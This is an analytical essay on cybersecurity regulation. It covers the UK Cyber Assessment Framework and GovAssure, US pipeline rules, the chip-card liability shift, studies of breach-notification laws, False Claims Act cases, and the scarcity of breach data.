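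The grade could also drop with no change to the machines. If the company cancelled the order for new control computers, another of the five statements, that it is pursuing a replacement, would no longer be true. That seems fair, because temporary protection tends to become permanent when nobody plans to remove it.

The NCSC describes achieving all 41 outcomes as some way beyond basic security and does not expect it of every organisation. Each regulator or other oversight body sets a target, called a profile, which lists the outcomes an organisation must achieve fully, those it may achieve partially and those that do not apply. The oversight body can choose these by deciding what kind of attacker the organisation should be able to withstand. The NCSC leaves that decision to the oversight body, so the framework does not by itself determine how much security is enough.

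### What "outcome" means here

In the CAF, as elsewhere in cybersecurity, an outcome is a condition of the organisation, not a breach rate. The NCSC describes the assessment as "primarily a matter of expert judgement". An organisation fails the outcome on assurance if it assumes that its defences work because it has had no known problems. This is sensible, but it means a good grade is a prediction about security that still needs checking against actual incidents.

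Many of the indicators are ordinary controls or process requirements. To achieve the outcome on logins, an organisation must use multi-factor login or something equally strong for all users of its essential systems, and review the list of users at least every six months. PCI DSS has similar requirements, but a CAF assessor may accept another way of achieving the same result.

Other CAF indicators describe problems that are hard to put in a list of controls. For example, an organisation fails the outcome on monitoring skills if its analysts are overwhelmed by the number of alerts. Target's staff saw some of the intruders' activity in 2013 and decided not to act. An assessor would still have had to recognise that the analysts were overwhelmed, and the security centre may have looked busy but competent.

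### What version 4.0 changed

The NCSC released version 4.0 on 6 August 2025, according to NCC Group's *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4*. It adds two contributing outcomes to the 39 in version 3.2, one on understanding attackers' methods and motives and the other on developing and maintaining software securely. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2025) also lists changes to security monitoring and threat hunting (searching a network for intruders that automatic tools have missed). Version 4.0 also has new material on artificial intelligence, including attacks on systems that make automated decisions.

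The new outcome on attackers shows how demanding the top grade can be. To get "partially achieved", an organisation must understand common attacks and use that knowledge to manage risk. To get "achieved", it must also work out the steps a capable, well-funded attacker would take to reach a likely target, and justify the measures it would use to stop the attacker at each step. Senate staff did a similar exercise for Target after the breach.

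*Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) v4.0 Explained* (Hudson, 2025) counts 108 new indicators. An outcome-based framework therefore goes out of date too, because its indicators have to describe current practice.

Organisations have been slow to move to version 4.0. The Government Security Group's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026), a sample report for reviewers of government systems, still uses version 3.2. The local government ministry (MHCLG) is keeping councils on 3.2 for now. Its *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government* explains that the NCSC had not yet released the profiles for version 4.0. Without a profile, councils would not know which of the 41 outcomes they had to reach.

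### The regulators of essential services

The NCSC has no power to enforce the framework. Regulators get their powers from the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which cover operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as some online services. The regulations require "appropriate and proportionate" measures against cyber risk, and regulators can fine an organisation up to £17 million. Each regulator decides whether its operators should use the CAF and which profile they must meet.

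The government has reviewed the regulations twice. In 2020 it concluded that operators were improving their security but that it was too early to judge the long-term effect. In 2022 it found that just over half of the operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since 2018. This is a modest result after four years, and it measures activity rather than the outcomes the regime is supposed to assess. The reviewers could not have learned much from incident reports, because operators had to report only incidents that significantly disrupted the essential service. They did not have to report an intruder who stole data or stayed hidden without causing such disruption.

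The government announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would bring data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT under the regulations, require reports of more kinds of incident, and raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill was still going through Parliament on 16 April 2026, according to a written answer from Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister.

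### GovAssure and what it found

Government departments use the CAF under a separate scheme called GovAssure, which began in April 2023. Until then, departments assessed themselves once a year against minimum standards, and nobody checked their answers. The Government Security Group's *GovAssure guidance* (2025) sets out the scheme's five stages.

1. The organisation describes its mission and identifies its essential services.
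2. It identifies the critical systems behind those services, chooses which to assess that year, and assigns each a "baseline" or "enhanced" profile.
3. It assesses each chosen system against the CAF, using an online tool.
4. A reviewer checks the self-assessment and the evidence. Lead departments and organisations that run critical national infrastructure must use an independent assessor, while others can use reviewers from another organisation.
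5. The reviewer writes a final report with recommendations, and the organisation agrees a plan for improvement.

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examined the first year of assessments, which ran to July 2024, in *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Thirty-five organisations had assessed 72 critical systems, and independent reviewers had checked 58 of those systems. The reviewers found significant gaps, including in basics such as knowing what equipment a department had, monitoring it and planning for an attack. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high".

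The National Audit Office also found that departments had "largely overestimated" their own resilience, and that the weaker ones did so most. This is good evidence for adding a reviewer to a self-assessment. GovAssure revealed such problems within its first full year, whereas under FISMA, agencies reported steadily higher accreditation rates until GAO examined the files.

The results cover only a small part of the government's systems, though. Departments chose how many systems to put forward, and most chose between one and three. The Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office team that ran the scheme, had not tried to count the total number of critical systems.

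The group also left out "legacy" systems, meaning outdated ones still in use. Departments reported at least 228 of them in March 2024, and 63 had a high likelihood and impact of something going wrong. The group excluded them on the grounds that many of the recommended controls would not apply. That is an odd reason, since an outcome-based assessment is supposed to cope with unusual cases. The CAF has indicators for unsupported software, as the water company example shows, so a reviewer could have judged whether a department had isolated its old machines. Because of the exclusion, the government had no detailed assessment of the risk from the systems that are often the easiest to attack.

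The gaps remained after they were found. By August 2024 the group had agreed improvement plans with departments, but by November it had not asked for progress reports. Departments could not confirm full funding until the government's 2025 spending review ended, and some had already cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities. The group's role was mainly to offer guidance and support, not to order departments to act, which had also been the weakness of FISMA at OPM.

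Later results look similar. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that the first two years of GovAssure had shown significant gaps and widespread weakness in fundamental controls, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Departments may still have improved, since they may have assessed different systems in the second year. The science and technology department (DSIT), which now leads on the subject, calls the risk "critically high" in its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) and concedes that the government will miss its goal of making all its organisations resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030.

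DSIT's plan to remedy this promises more central direction, with mandatory requirements, clearer accountability and more than £210 million for a central cyber unit. The government is keeping its outcome-based assessment but no longer expects a poor grade alone to make departments act.

### Whether it resists box-ticking

A department can easily treat the CAF as a checklist. The indicators come in columns headed "All the following statements are true", and a busy official can go down the column looking for a document to support each one. *Public sector needs to see Cyber Assessment Framework as more than box-ticking* (Think Digital Partners, 2023) reports that many departments still saw the framework as a tick-box exercise. In the article, Nigel Wakefield, who runs a cyber security consultancy for the public sector, argues for using the framework properly. His firm stands to gain if departments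 take it more seriously. The article also appeared at about the time GovAssure began, so it is not evidence of how departments behaved under that scheme.

GovAssure also involves a lot of writing. An organisation must write a summary of up to 1,500 words for every contributing outcome, as well as responding to the indicators, according to the Government Security Group's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance*. Version 3.2 has 39 outcomes, so the summaries for a single system can total 58,500 words. Version 4.0 would raise that limit to 61,500. A department that assessed three systems under version 3.2 could write up to 175,500 words, although it could presumably reuse much of the text on subjects such as its board.

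Critics of FISMA also complained about reused text. The GovAssure guidance makes reuse easier by listing what reviewers look for under each outcome and suggesting suitable evidence, such as board minutes. A good writer could produce a convincing summary for a poorly protected system.

The summaries can also distort grades in the other direction. Reviewers use them to decide whether to raise or lower a department's self-assessed grade, so a department with sound defences but few people to describe them might lose marks for its writing. This could explain some of the overestimation in the first year, since the weaker departments may also have had the least time to collect evidence.

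The framework's defenders can reply that 1,500 words is only an upper limit, and that an explanation is harder to fake than a ticked box. The guidance tells departments to be specific, to explain who is responsible for each control and to admit gaps. They must write a summary even when they have not achieved the outcome, so that the reviewer can give better advice. GAO found that FISMA's authorisation letters often had no such reasoning behind them.

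This reply depends on reviewers who can tell a sound explanation from a polished one, and they are scarce. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, and 70 per cent of the security architects in post were temporary. These figures cover departments, not reviewers, but reviewers come from the same pool of people. A department that uses its best people to prepare for a review also has fewer left to act on the findings.

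The government is trying to raise the standard of reviews. From the 2026/27 round, only companies in an NCSC assurance scheme for cyber auditors may carry out independent reviews, according to the Government Security Group's *GovAssure newsletters and updates* (2026). This should exclude the weakest reviewers, but it may also make the rest harder to book. Reviewers will still disagree in good faith over words such as "promptly". Having two reviewers grade the same systems separately would show how much they disagree.

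No study has yet linked CAF grades to incidents, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The National Audit Office found no single source of data on how common cyber threats to the public sector are. Even with good data, the first year's sample would have been too small. Suppose the 58 reviewed systems divided evenly into strong and weak, and good grades cut the yearly risk of a serious incident from 10 to 5 per cent. The weak half would then have about three incidents a year on average and the strong half between one and two, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. Researchers would need several years of results, or figures from every regulated sector.

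Officials have defended GovAssure as unfinished but useful, and have accepted that relying on departments to assess themselves was unrealistic, according to Computer Weekly. Computer Weekly (2025) also reports that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee praised the independent checks in May 2025. The first year's results support the case for these checks, because they show that reviewers can correct an organisation's flattering view of itself. However, this benefit comes from independent review, and reviewing departments against a good list of prescribed controls might have produced it too.

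### The American pipeline rules

The United States has tried both approaches on the same industry. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that supplied nearly half the East Coast's fuel after ransomware infected the company's business computers. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines. That July, it ordered the most critical operators to adopt specific protective measures by set deadlines.

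Operators objected that the deadlines were too short and that the measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls pumps and valves. An office can restart a computer to install an update, but a pipeline company may have to stop the flow of fuel first. TSA treated the text of the order as sensitive, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the complaints were fair.

In July 2022 TSA replaced the order with one that required four outcomes. Operators had to separate their networks so that the pipeline could keep running if the office systems were compromised, prevent unauthorised access, detect and respond to threats, and promptly reduce the risk from unpatched software. The first requirement addresses what went wrong at Colonial more directly than a list of antivirus settings would.

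TSA kept some control over the method by requiring each operator to submit, for its approval, a plan describing the operator's measures and the dates for completing them. Inspectors could then check the operator against its own plan. This approach requires expert judgement mainly when TSA approves the plan, whereas a CAF reviewer has to exercise it at each assessment. It makes inspections more predictable, but an operator that does not update its plan can be held to measures that no longer suit the threat.

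The change probably did produce rules that pipeline companies could follow without disrupting their work, which matters because an order that operators cannot safely carry out does not improve security. It is often presented as a success for outcome-based regulation, but no public figures compare intrusions under the two versions, and companies would be expected to prefer the version that gave them more freedom whether or not it improved security.

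## The case for liability and disclosure

TSA lets pipeline companies choose their own methods but still has to approve each plan. Advocates of liability would drop the approval requirement and rely on the cost and publicity of a breach to make companies careful.

### Who guards and who pays

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering, made the economic case in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), arguing that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. He put it more briefly in *The Threat*: "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break."

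The standard example is cash-machine fraud, which Lippard (2007) summarises in *The economics of information security* from a paper by Anderson and Tyler Moore. Britain at first held customers liable for the losses, while the United States held banks liable. This gave American banks a reason to secure their systems that British banks lacked. Britain later reversed its rule.

The Target breach had a similar problem. Target could have stopped the theft, but other companies' customers and banks bore much of the loss.

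Customers cannot easily correct this by choosing safer companies. In a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Moore wrote that most users cannot tell good security from bad. They also doubted that certificates would help, because some evaluation schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than products chosen at random. The law can instead make whoever could have prevented a loss bear it, or require companies to disclose the loss so that customers and investors can react. In principle, neither approach requires a regulator to know which controls work.

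### The chip-card liability shift

The card companies' contracts provided the clearest test. A thief could copy the data on a magnetic stripe onto a blank card and use it in a shop, so the data stolen from Target's tills were valuable. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so a copied card fails at a terminal that reads chips.

Banks that issued cards had historically paid the full cost of counterfeit fraud at merchants, according to Visa. A shop that bought a chip terminal was therefore mostly saving the bank's money. Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* (2017) explains that from 1 October 2015, the cost fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip. The merchant generally paid if a thief used a copy of a chip card at a terminal that read only magnetic stripes, while the bank paid if it had not issued a chip card.

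EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* states that the shift was not a mandate and that nobody would penalise a merchant for keeping its old terminals. Many merchants had been reluctant to spend around $1,000 on a new one, according to *Americans Have Had Chip Cards for a Year*, but the prospect of paying for fraud gave them a reason to. Visa (2019) reports that the number of US merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, or 80 per cent of storefronts.

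Between September 2015 and March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87 per cent at merchants that had upgraded their terminals and by 62 per cent across all US merchants. The gap suggests that some thieves moved to shops with old terminals. If the upgraded merchants had suffered 80 per cent of the counterfeit fraud in 2015, in line with their later share of storefronts, fraud at the other merchants must have risen by almost 40 per cent.

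Thieves could also move online, where no terminal reads the chip. Visa's figures show that the overall rate of card-present fraud fell by 40 per cent, but they cover only that and counterfeit fraud, so it is impossible to tell from them how much fraud moved to websites or whether total card fraud fell.

At the same time, banks increased the number of Visa chip cards in use from 159 million to 521 million, and terminals could not have reduced fraud without these cards. Since October 2012, Visa had also rewarded merchants that upgraded their terminals by letting them skip the annual PCI DSS validation. Then in October 2016 it weakened the new rule by allowing banks to charge a merchant for no more than ten counterfeit transactions per account. Convenience Store News' *Visa Rolls Out Initiatives to Help With EMV Migration* reports that the limit was to last until April 2018, and that Visa expected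 this and another change to cut the value of fraud charged to merchants by 15 per cent. It is unclear how much merchants paid in total. Shortly after the shift, a Visa spokesperson told Digital Transactions that they had no data on it.

The chip itself stopped counterfeits, and the liability shift probably made merchants install chip terminals sooner. But the card companies were in effect prescribing a control rather than letting merchants choose their own. A shop that caught counterfeit cards in some other way was still liable for any it missed, while a shop with a chip terminal generally was not.

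Card fraud also suits liability unusually well. Each loss is a sum of money tied to one transaction at one terminal, and a contract determines who pays. The harm is harder to trace when a company leaks addresses or medical records.

### Whether notification laws made people safer

American states have relied mainly on disclosure to deal with leaks of personal data. California passed the first breach-notification law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. A company that loses personal data must tell the people affected, who can then watch their accounts or freeze their credit. Legislators also hoped that the cost and embarrassment of notification would make companies invest in security.

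Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, tested the laws' effect on identity theft using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The complaints came from all 50 states and were counted in half-year periods from 2002 to 2009. Because states passed their laws at different times, they could compare the change in identity theft in states that had a law with the change in states that did not yet have one. They also controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

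The working paper puts the reduction at 5.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 9.8), or about 13,600 fewer complaints a year. The published version by Romanosky and colleagues gives 6.1 per cent. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an early draft, with data only to 2007, had found about 2 per cent. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

The paper describes this as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but the complaints covered identity theft from every cause. If breaches caused 35 per cent of cases, the highest estimate the researchers cite, breach-related theft would have had to fall by about 16 per cent to reduce the total by 5.7 per cent. That is possible, but it is a large effect for letters that many people ignore. In one survey the researchers cite, 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored them.

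The effect of breach notification laws on identity theft may not have lasted. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) also found less identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches, even in states that let residents sue companies for late notice.

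Breach counts are hard to interpret because notification laws reveal breaches that companies would once have hidden, which could mask a real fall. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches for this reason. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* did count them, and found significantly fewer at firms after the laws took effect. Those firms were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. Better reporting cannot easily explain the fall, since it would tend to raise the count, but the two studies' findings on the same laws still conflict.

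Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, avoided the reporting problem by measuring how up to date companies kept their web server software. A web server normally sends out the version number of its software, and the Internet Archive has stored these numbers for years. Murciano-Goroff collected them for 213,810 companies and compared those headquartered in California with those elsewhere, before and after the 2002 law. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so the measure is somewhat related to security outcomes.

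The law led Californian firms to run server software that was 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer, according to the paper's abstract. The figure in its introduction is 1.7 per cent, or about ten days, so the average software was well over a year and a half old. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. The true effect may be larger, because the law also covered companies in other states with Californian customers, and some of those were in the comparison group.

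One explanation is that disclosure costs companies less than legislators expected. Romanosky and colleagues point to the retailer TJX, which reported costs of $178 million after a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record. A year later its quarterly profits were up 47 per cent. In *“Better” Security Breach Notification Laws* (2009), Winn argues that the laws impose high costs on a few businesses and give most others only weak incentives to change their systems.

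### Notification with and without security rules

Weak incentives might work better alongside other rules. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) compared industries that had only notification laws with healthcare and finance, which had federal security rules before those laws. The federal rules were mostly process requirements.

Thaw studied 2,107 breaches at US organisations from 2000 to 2010, using a public database that volunteers compiled. Reports rose as the notification laws spread and peaked around the summer of 2008. They then fell almost four times as fast in industries without federal security rules as in those with them.

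Thaw interprets this as evidence for the federal rules, although it appears to be evidence against them. He assumes that all organisations had similar incentives to improve and that there is a limit to how far anyone can reduce breaches. On those assumptions, healthcare and finance improved more slowly because they had already made many of the possible improvements. He infers that notification combined with security regulation may be "as much as four times more effective" at preventing breaches than notification alone.

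The data do not support such a precise claim. Breaches would also have declined slowly if healthcare and finance had made little effort. The group without federal rules had 1,297 of the breaches and the regulated group had 810, so the same percentage fall would have looked steeper in the first group. The decline in the regulated group was also too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.12), although Thaw attributes this to a few unusual months. He acknowledges that the ratio changed when he moved the date of the peak, and that the result depends on equal incentives.

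His interviews with nine heads of security at large organisations are more informative. Most notification laws exempt encrypted data, so a company that encrypts a laptop does not have to tell anyone when an employee loses it. One healthcare organisation encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time. Another interviewee said that security investment had moved "essentially to crypto", away from defences against increasingly sophisticated attacks. The laws were supposed to let companies choose their own controls, but in practice they steered companies towards encryption, which protects a lost laptop well but does little against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

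### Liability for claiming to comply

Liability law relies directly on compliance standards when it punishes false claims of compliance. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a contract's terms when seeking payment. Defence contracts commonly require the 110 controls in the NIST SP 800-171 standard. A contractor can be liable for a false certification even if nobody has attacked it, and many cases begin with a whistleblower, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*.

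LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics to the US Navy, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110. Government auditors gave it a negative score in 2024, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Scores can fall below zero because assessors deduct points for each missing control. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the alleged failings lasted from May 2021 to March 2025. The company settled in June 2026 for $507,144.

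Other recent settlements range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. Swiss Automation, which makes machine parts, paid about $420,000 in December 2025 over poor protection of technical drawings (Lollar, *NIST SP Standards Strike Again*). In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 (Shumaker, *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act Risk*). In May 2025, a defence contractor and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business settled for $8.4 million. The buyer had inherited the liability (Mayer Brown, 2026), which gives companies a reason to check a target's security before buying it.

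In these cases, the government does not have to trace a loss to a missing control, which is the hardest part of a lawsuit over a breach. The cases also penalize contractors for misreporting their controls in self-assessments, something that usually carries no penalty. But because the penalty is for misreporting, the law can improve security only as much as the required controls do. CMMC now adds outside checks for some of the same contractors.

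Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Following a standard remains voluntary under these safe-harbour laws, but they make it the cheapest way to prepare for a lawsuit. They also raise the same question that was disputed in the Heartland and Hannaford cases, since a court must decide after a breach whether the company had really been following the standard.

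### Objections to relying on liability

Companies will not expect to pay damages if most victims cannot win in court. Victims often cannot show who harmed them. In a survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56 per cent of identity theft victims did not know how the thief had obtained their data. American courts have also disagreed about whether victims whose data has been stolen can sue before anyone misuses it. Vaaler and Greenwood contrast a 2017 appeals court ruling, which allowed such a case against the health insurer CareFirst, with a 2012 ruling in another circuit that went the other way.

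Companies also cannot pay more than they own. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets has a 10 per cent chance each year of a breach that would cost other people $10 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100,000. The company has no financial reason to spend $500,000 on prevention, even if that would eliminate the risk.

Insurance would cover the victims' losses more fully, but it would also weaken the company's motive to prevent them, unless the insurer charged careless customers more. To do that, the insurer has to judge each customer's security, and it may end up using a checklist of its own.

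The objection most specific to cybersecurity is that companies may avoid learning about their own breaches. A notification duty generally begins when a company knows or reasonably believes that someone has taken personal data, and a company that keeps few logs may never reach that point. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) warns that organisations with weak security may not detect a breach, so the law puts the least pressure on some of the organisations that need it most. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts similar avoidance by a firm that expects its own analysis to bring new costs.

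Lower penalties would give companies less reason to hide breaches, but Murciano-Goroff points out that they might also reduce the incentive to prevent them. The alternative is to require companies to keep logs and investigate suspicious activity, and to punish those that don't. That would be a process requirement, and someone would have to check compliance. Thaw's later essay, *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, accordingly recommends disclosure duties only as part of a broader set of security rules.

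## Why data on breaches are scarce, and how that shaped the rules

Nobody knows how many organisations suffer a serious breach each year or which controls would have stopped those breaches. Every American state has a breach notification law, but these laws cover only leaks of personal data and let companies report little detail. Regulators have therefore written most security rules without being able to check them against results.

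### How breaches go unrecorded

A breach becomes useful evidence only if the victim notices it, admits it and records how it happened. Even Target, which had a security centre, needed the Justice Department to alert it to its breach. A small firm may never find out that it has been breached.

Firms that do notice a breach can expect lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so they have good reason to say little. In the United States, attorney-client privilege keeps a company's communications with its lawyer confidential and can extend to investigators the lawyer hires, so breached companies often call a lawyer first and have the lawyer hire the investigators. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023).

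Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators between 2020 and 2022. After a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, many lawyers doubted they could keep a forensic report out of court, so they preferred not to have one. About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed normally told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements either, so even the victim may learn little from its own breach. The researchers warn that they cannot tell from interviews how common these practices are.

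Payment card breaches are better documented than other kinds. The card industry requires a breached company to admit an approved investigator and share the findings, which may be why Verizon could compare nearly 300 card breaches. After its 2013 breach, Target ran one investigation for the card companies and another under its lawyers, and a court ruled that the second was privileged.

Law firms openly recommend caution with forensic reports. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* warns that a report not protected by legal privilege can become "a roadmap for plaintiffs". Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a sharp rise in breach lawsuits since 2020, possibly because a California law allows damages of $100 to $750 per person. Liability gives companies a reason to write less down, although it is meant to make them more careful.

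Even a complete record of breaches would leave out the firms that were not breached. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that organisations rarely collect data on the defences that worked. Suppose 60 of 100 breached firms had no multi-factor login. If 60 per cent of all firms also lack multi-factor login, the figure shows no connection with breaches. If only 20 per cent of all firms lack it, the same figure means that firms without it are six times as likely to be breached.

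Old data also lose value as attackers change their methods. A control that stopped most intrusions five years ago may stop few today, partly because so many firms adopted it.

### How many firms a trial would need

The cleanest way to test a rule would be to apply it to some firms at random and compare their breaches with those of the rest. Suppose 2 per cent of firms suffer a serious breach each year and the rule halves that. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power), with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rule does nothing. The number of firms needed in each group is approximately

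n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the breach rates without and with the rule. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent standards. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the result is 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 firms in each group.

| Yearly rate without the rule | Yearly rate with the rule | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
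| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 47 million |

A trial needs about 70 breaches across its two groups to detect a halving of the breach rate, whatever that rate is, so it needs more firms when breaches are rarer. It also needs more firms when the rule has a smaller effect. If the rule cut breaches by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 per cent, each group would need about 10,800 firms.

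Undetected breaches make a rule's effect even harder to measure. If firms notice only half their breaches, the observed rates in the main example fall to 1 and 0.5 per cent, and the trial needs twice as many firms. If a rule also improves detection, reported breaches may not fall even when actual breaches do. Suppose a rule halves the breach rate from 2 to 1 per cent but raises the share of breaches that firms notice from 40 to 80 per cent. Firms would report breaches at a rate of 0.8 per cent with or without the rule.

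A trial that follows firms for longer needs fewer of them. Over five years, about 470 firms in each group would be enough for the main example. By then, though, attackers might have changed their methods, and the results would apply to a threat that no longer existed. Few regulators also oversee enough organisations for such a trial. CISA's directives apply to only about a hundred civilian agencies, and it would be hard to justify exempting half of them.

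### Why safeguards accumulate

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that some security claims could not be disproved by any amount of data. He reasons that a successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no observation proves it is secure, because a future attack may defeat it.

One breach of a system that has a safeguard is enough to refute the claim that the safeguard is sufficient. Refuting the claim that it is necessary would require finding a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that does not disprove the advice against short passwords, since someone could still guess it.

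It might seem safer to claim only that a safeguard improves security. But if firms with and without the safeguard suffer equally, its supporters still have three replies:

- The safeguard is a second line of defence. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers have so far found an easier way in, but may turn to this one later.
- The attack is too rare for the comparison to detect a difference.

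Each of these may be true. But if supporters accept no result as evidence against a safeguard, the list of safeguards can only grow as new attacks justify additions. Nobody can rank the safeguards either, because choosing between two untested ones depends on whose assumptions sound more plausible.

Herley's main example is the usual advice to make passwords long, complex, unique and frequently changed. He found no evidence that it improves outcomes. The US standards body NIST set out the assumptions behind its password rules but made clear that they had no empirical support. Following all the advice can also be impossible. Someone who used a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

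*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories should. This suits claims that a defence is sufficient, since every successful attack is a counterexample, but it does not help identify defences that firms could drop.

Regulators do sometimes drop a safeguard. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop making people change their passwords routinely, after research had shown that users tend to make small, predictable changes. This fits a remedy Herley suggests, which is to state in advance the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. "Changing passwords improves security" is too vague to test, but researchers could test whether a thief with an old password would usually fail to guess the new one, and they found that the thief could often guess it.

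### What regulators ask for instead

Coglianese and Lazer's case for process requirements is that a regulator that cannot observe results can still observe activities, such as whether a firm wrote a risk assessment, trained its staff or tested its controls. Congress has a similar difficulty when it decides which programmes to fund. The Congressional Research Service points out that without independent data on risk, members must rely on claims from agencies and interested parties.

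Scarce data are only one possible explanation for rules about activities. Firms want to know before an inspection whether they will pass, and a regulator that imposes a fine needs a rule clear enough to defend in court. A rule such as "train all staff every year" meets both needs better than "be hard to break into". Industry also writes some of the standards, including PCI DSS. Accounting firms perform SOC 2 assessments, and accountants are used to checking records and signatures.

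Card companies relied on the liability shift for counterfeit fraud, which is easy to trace, but wrote about 250 requirements for stolen data, which is much harder to trace. The same industry wrote both sets of rules, so industry authorship alone cannot explain the difference. How easily the harm can be observed probably explains part of it, though this is a rough comparison.

FISMA's report card left out the results of agencies' tests even though agencies had them, so a shortage of breach data cannot explain the omission. The shortage explains why few rules set a maximum breach rate, but not why so many rely on document checks when a regulator could check the state of the computers. Legal convenience and auditors' habits explain that better.

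### Attempts to fill the gap

The most ambitious American attempt is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under the rule that CISA proposed in April 2024, organisations in 16 sectors would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). They would also have to keep related records for two years, and CISA could issue subpoenas (Infosecurity Magazine, *US*, 2026).

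None of these duties is in force yet. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies had objected that the proposal covered too many of them, overlapped with other rules and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

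CIRCIA could largely solve the problem of sample size. If 2 per cent of 316,000 entities had a reportable incident each year, CISA would receive more than 6,000 reports. The act also removes one of the lawyers' reasons for silence, because a company does not lose legal privilege by reporting under it. But the reports will describe only victims. To learn which controls help, CISA would also have to ask a random sample of the other organisations which controls they have. The act is mainly meant for other purposes, which Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) lists as helping victims, spotting trends and warning other potential targets.

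Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to disclose an incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA. The rule makes some large breaches public quickly, but it excludes private companies and immaterial incidents, and companies can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response. The same article advises companies to assess incidents within a privileged internal investigation, so increased reporting may not lead to more forensic reports.

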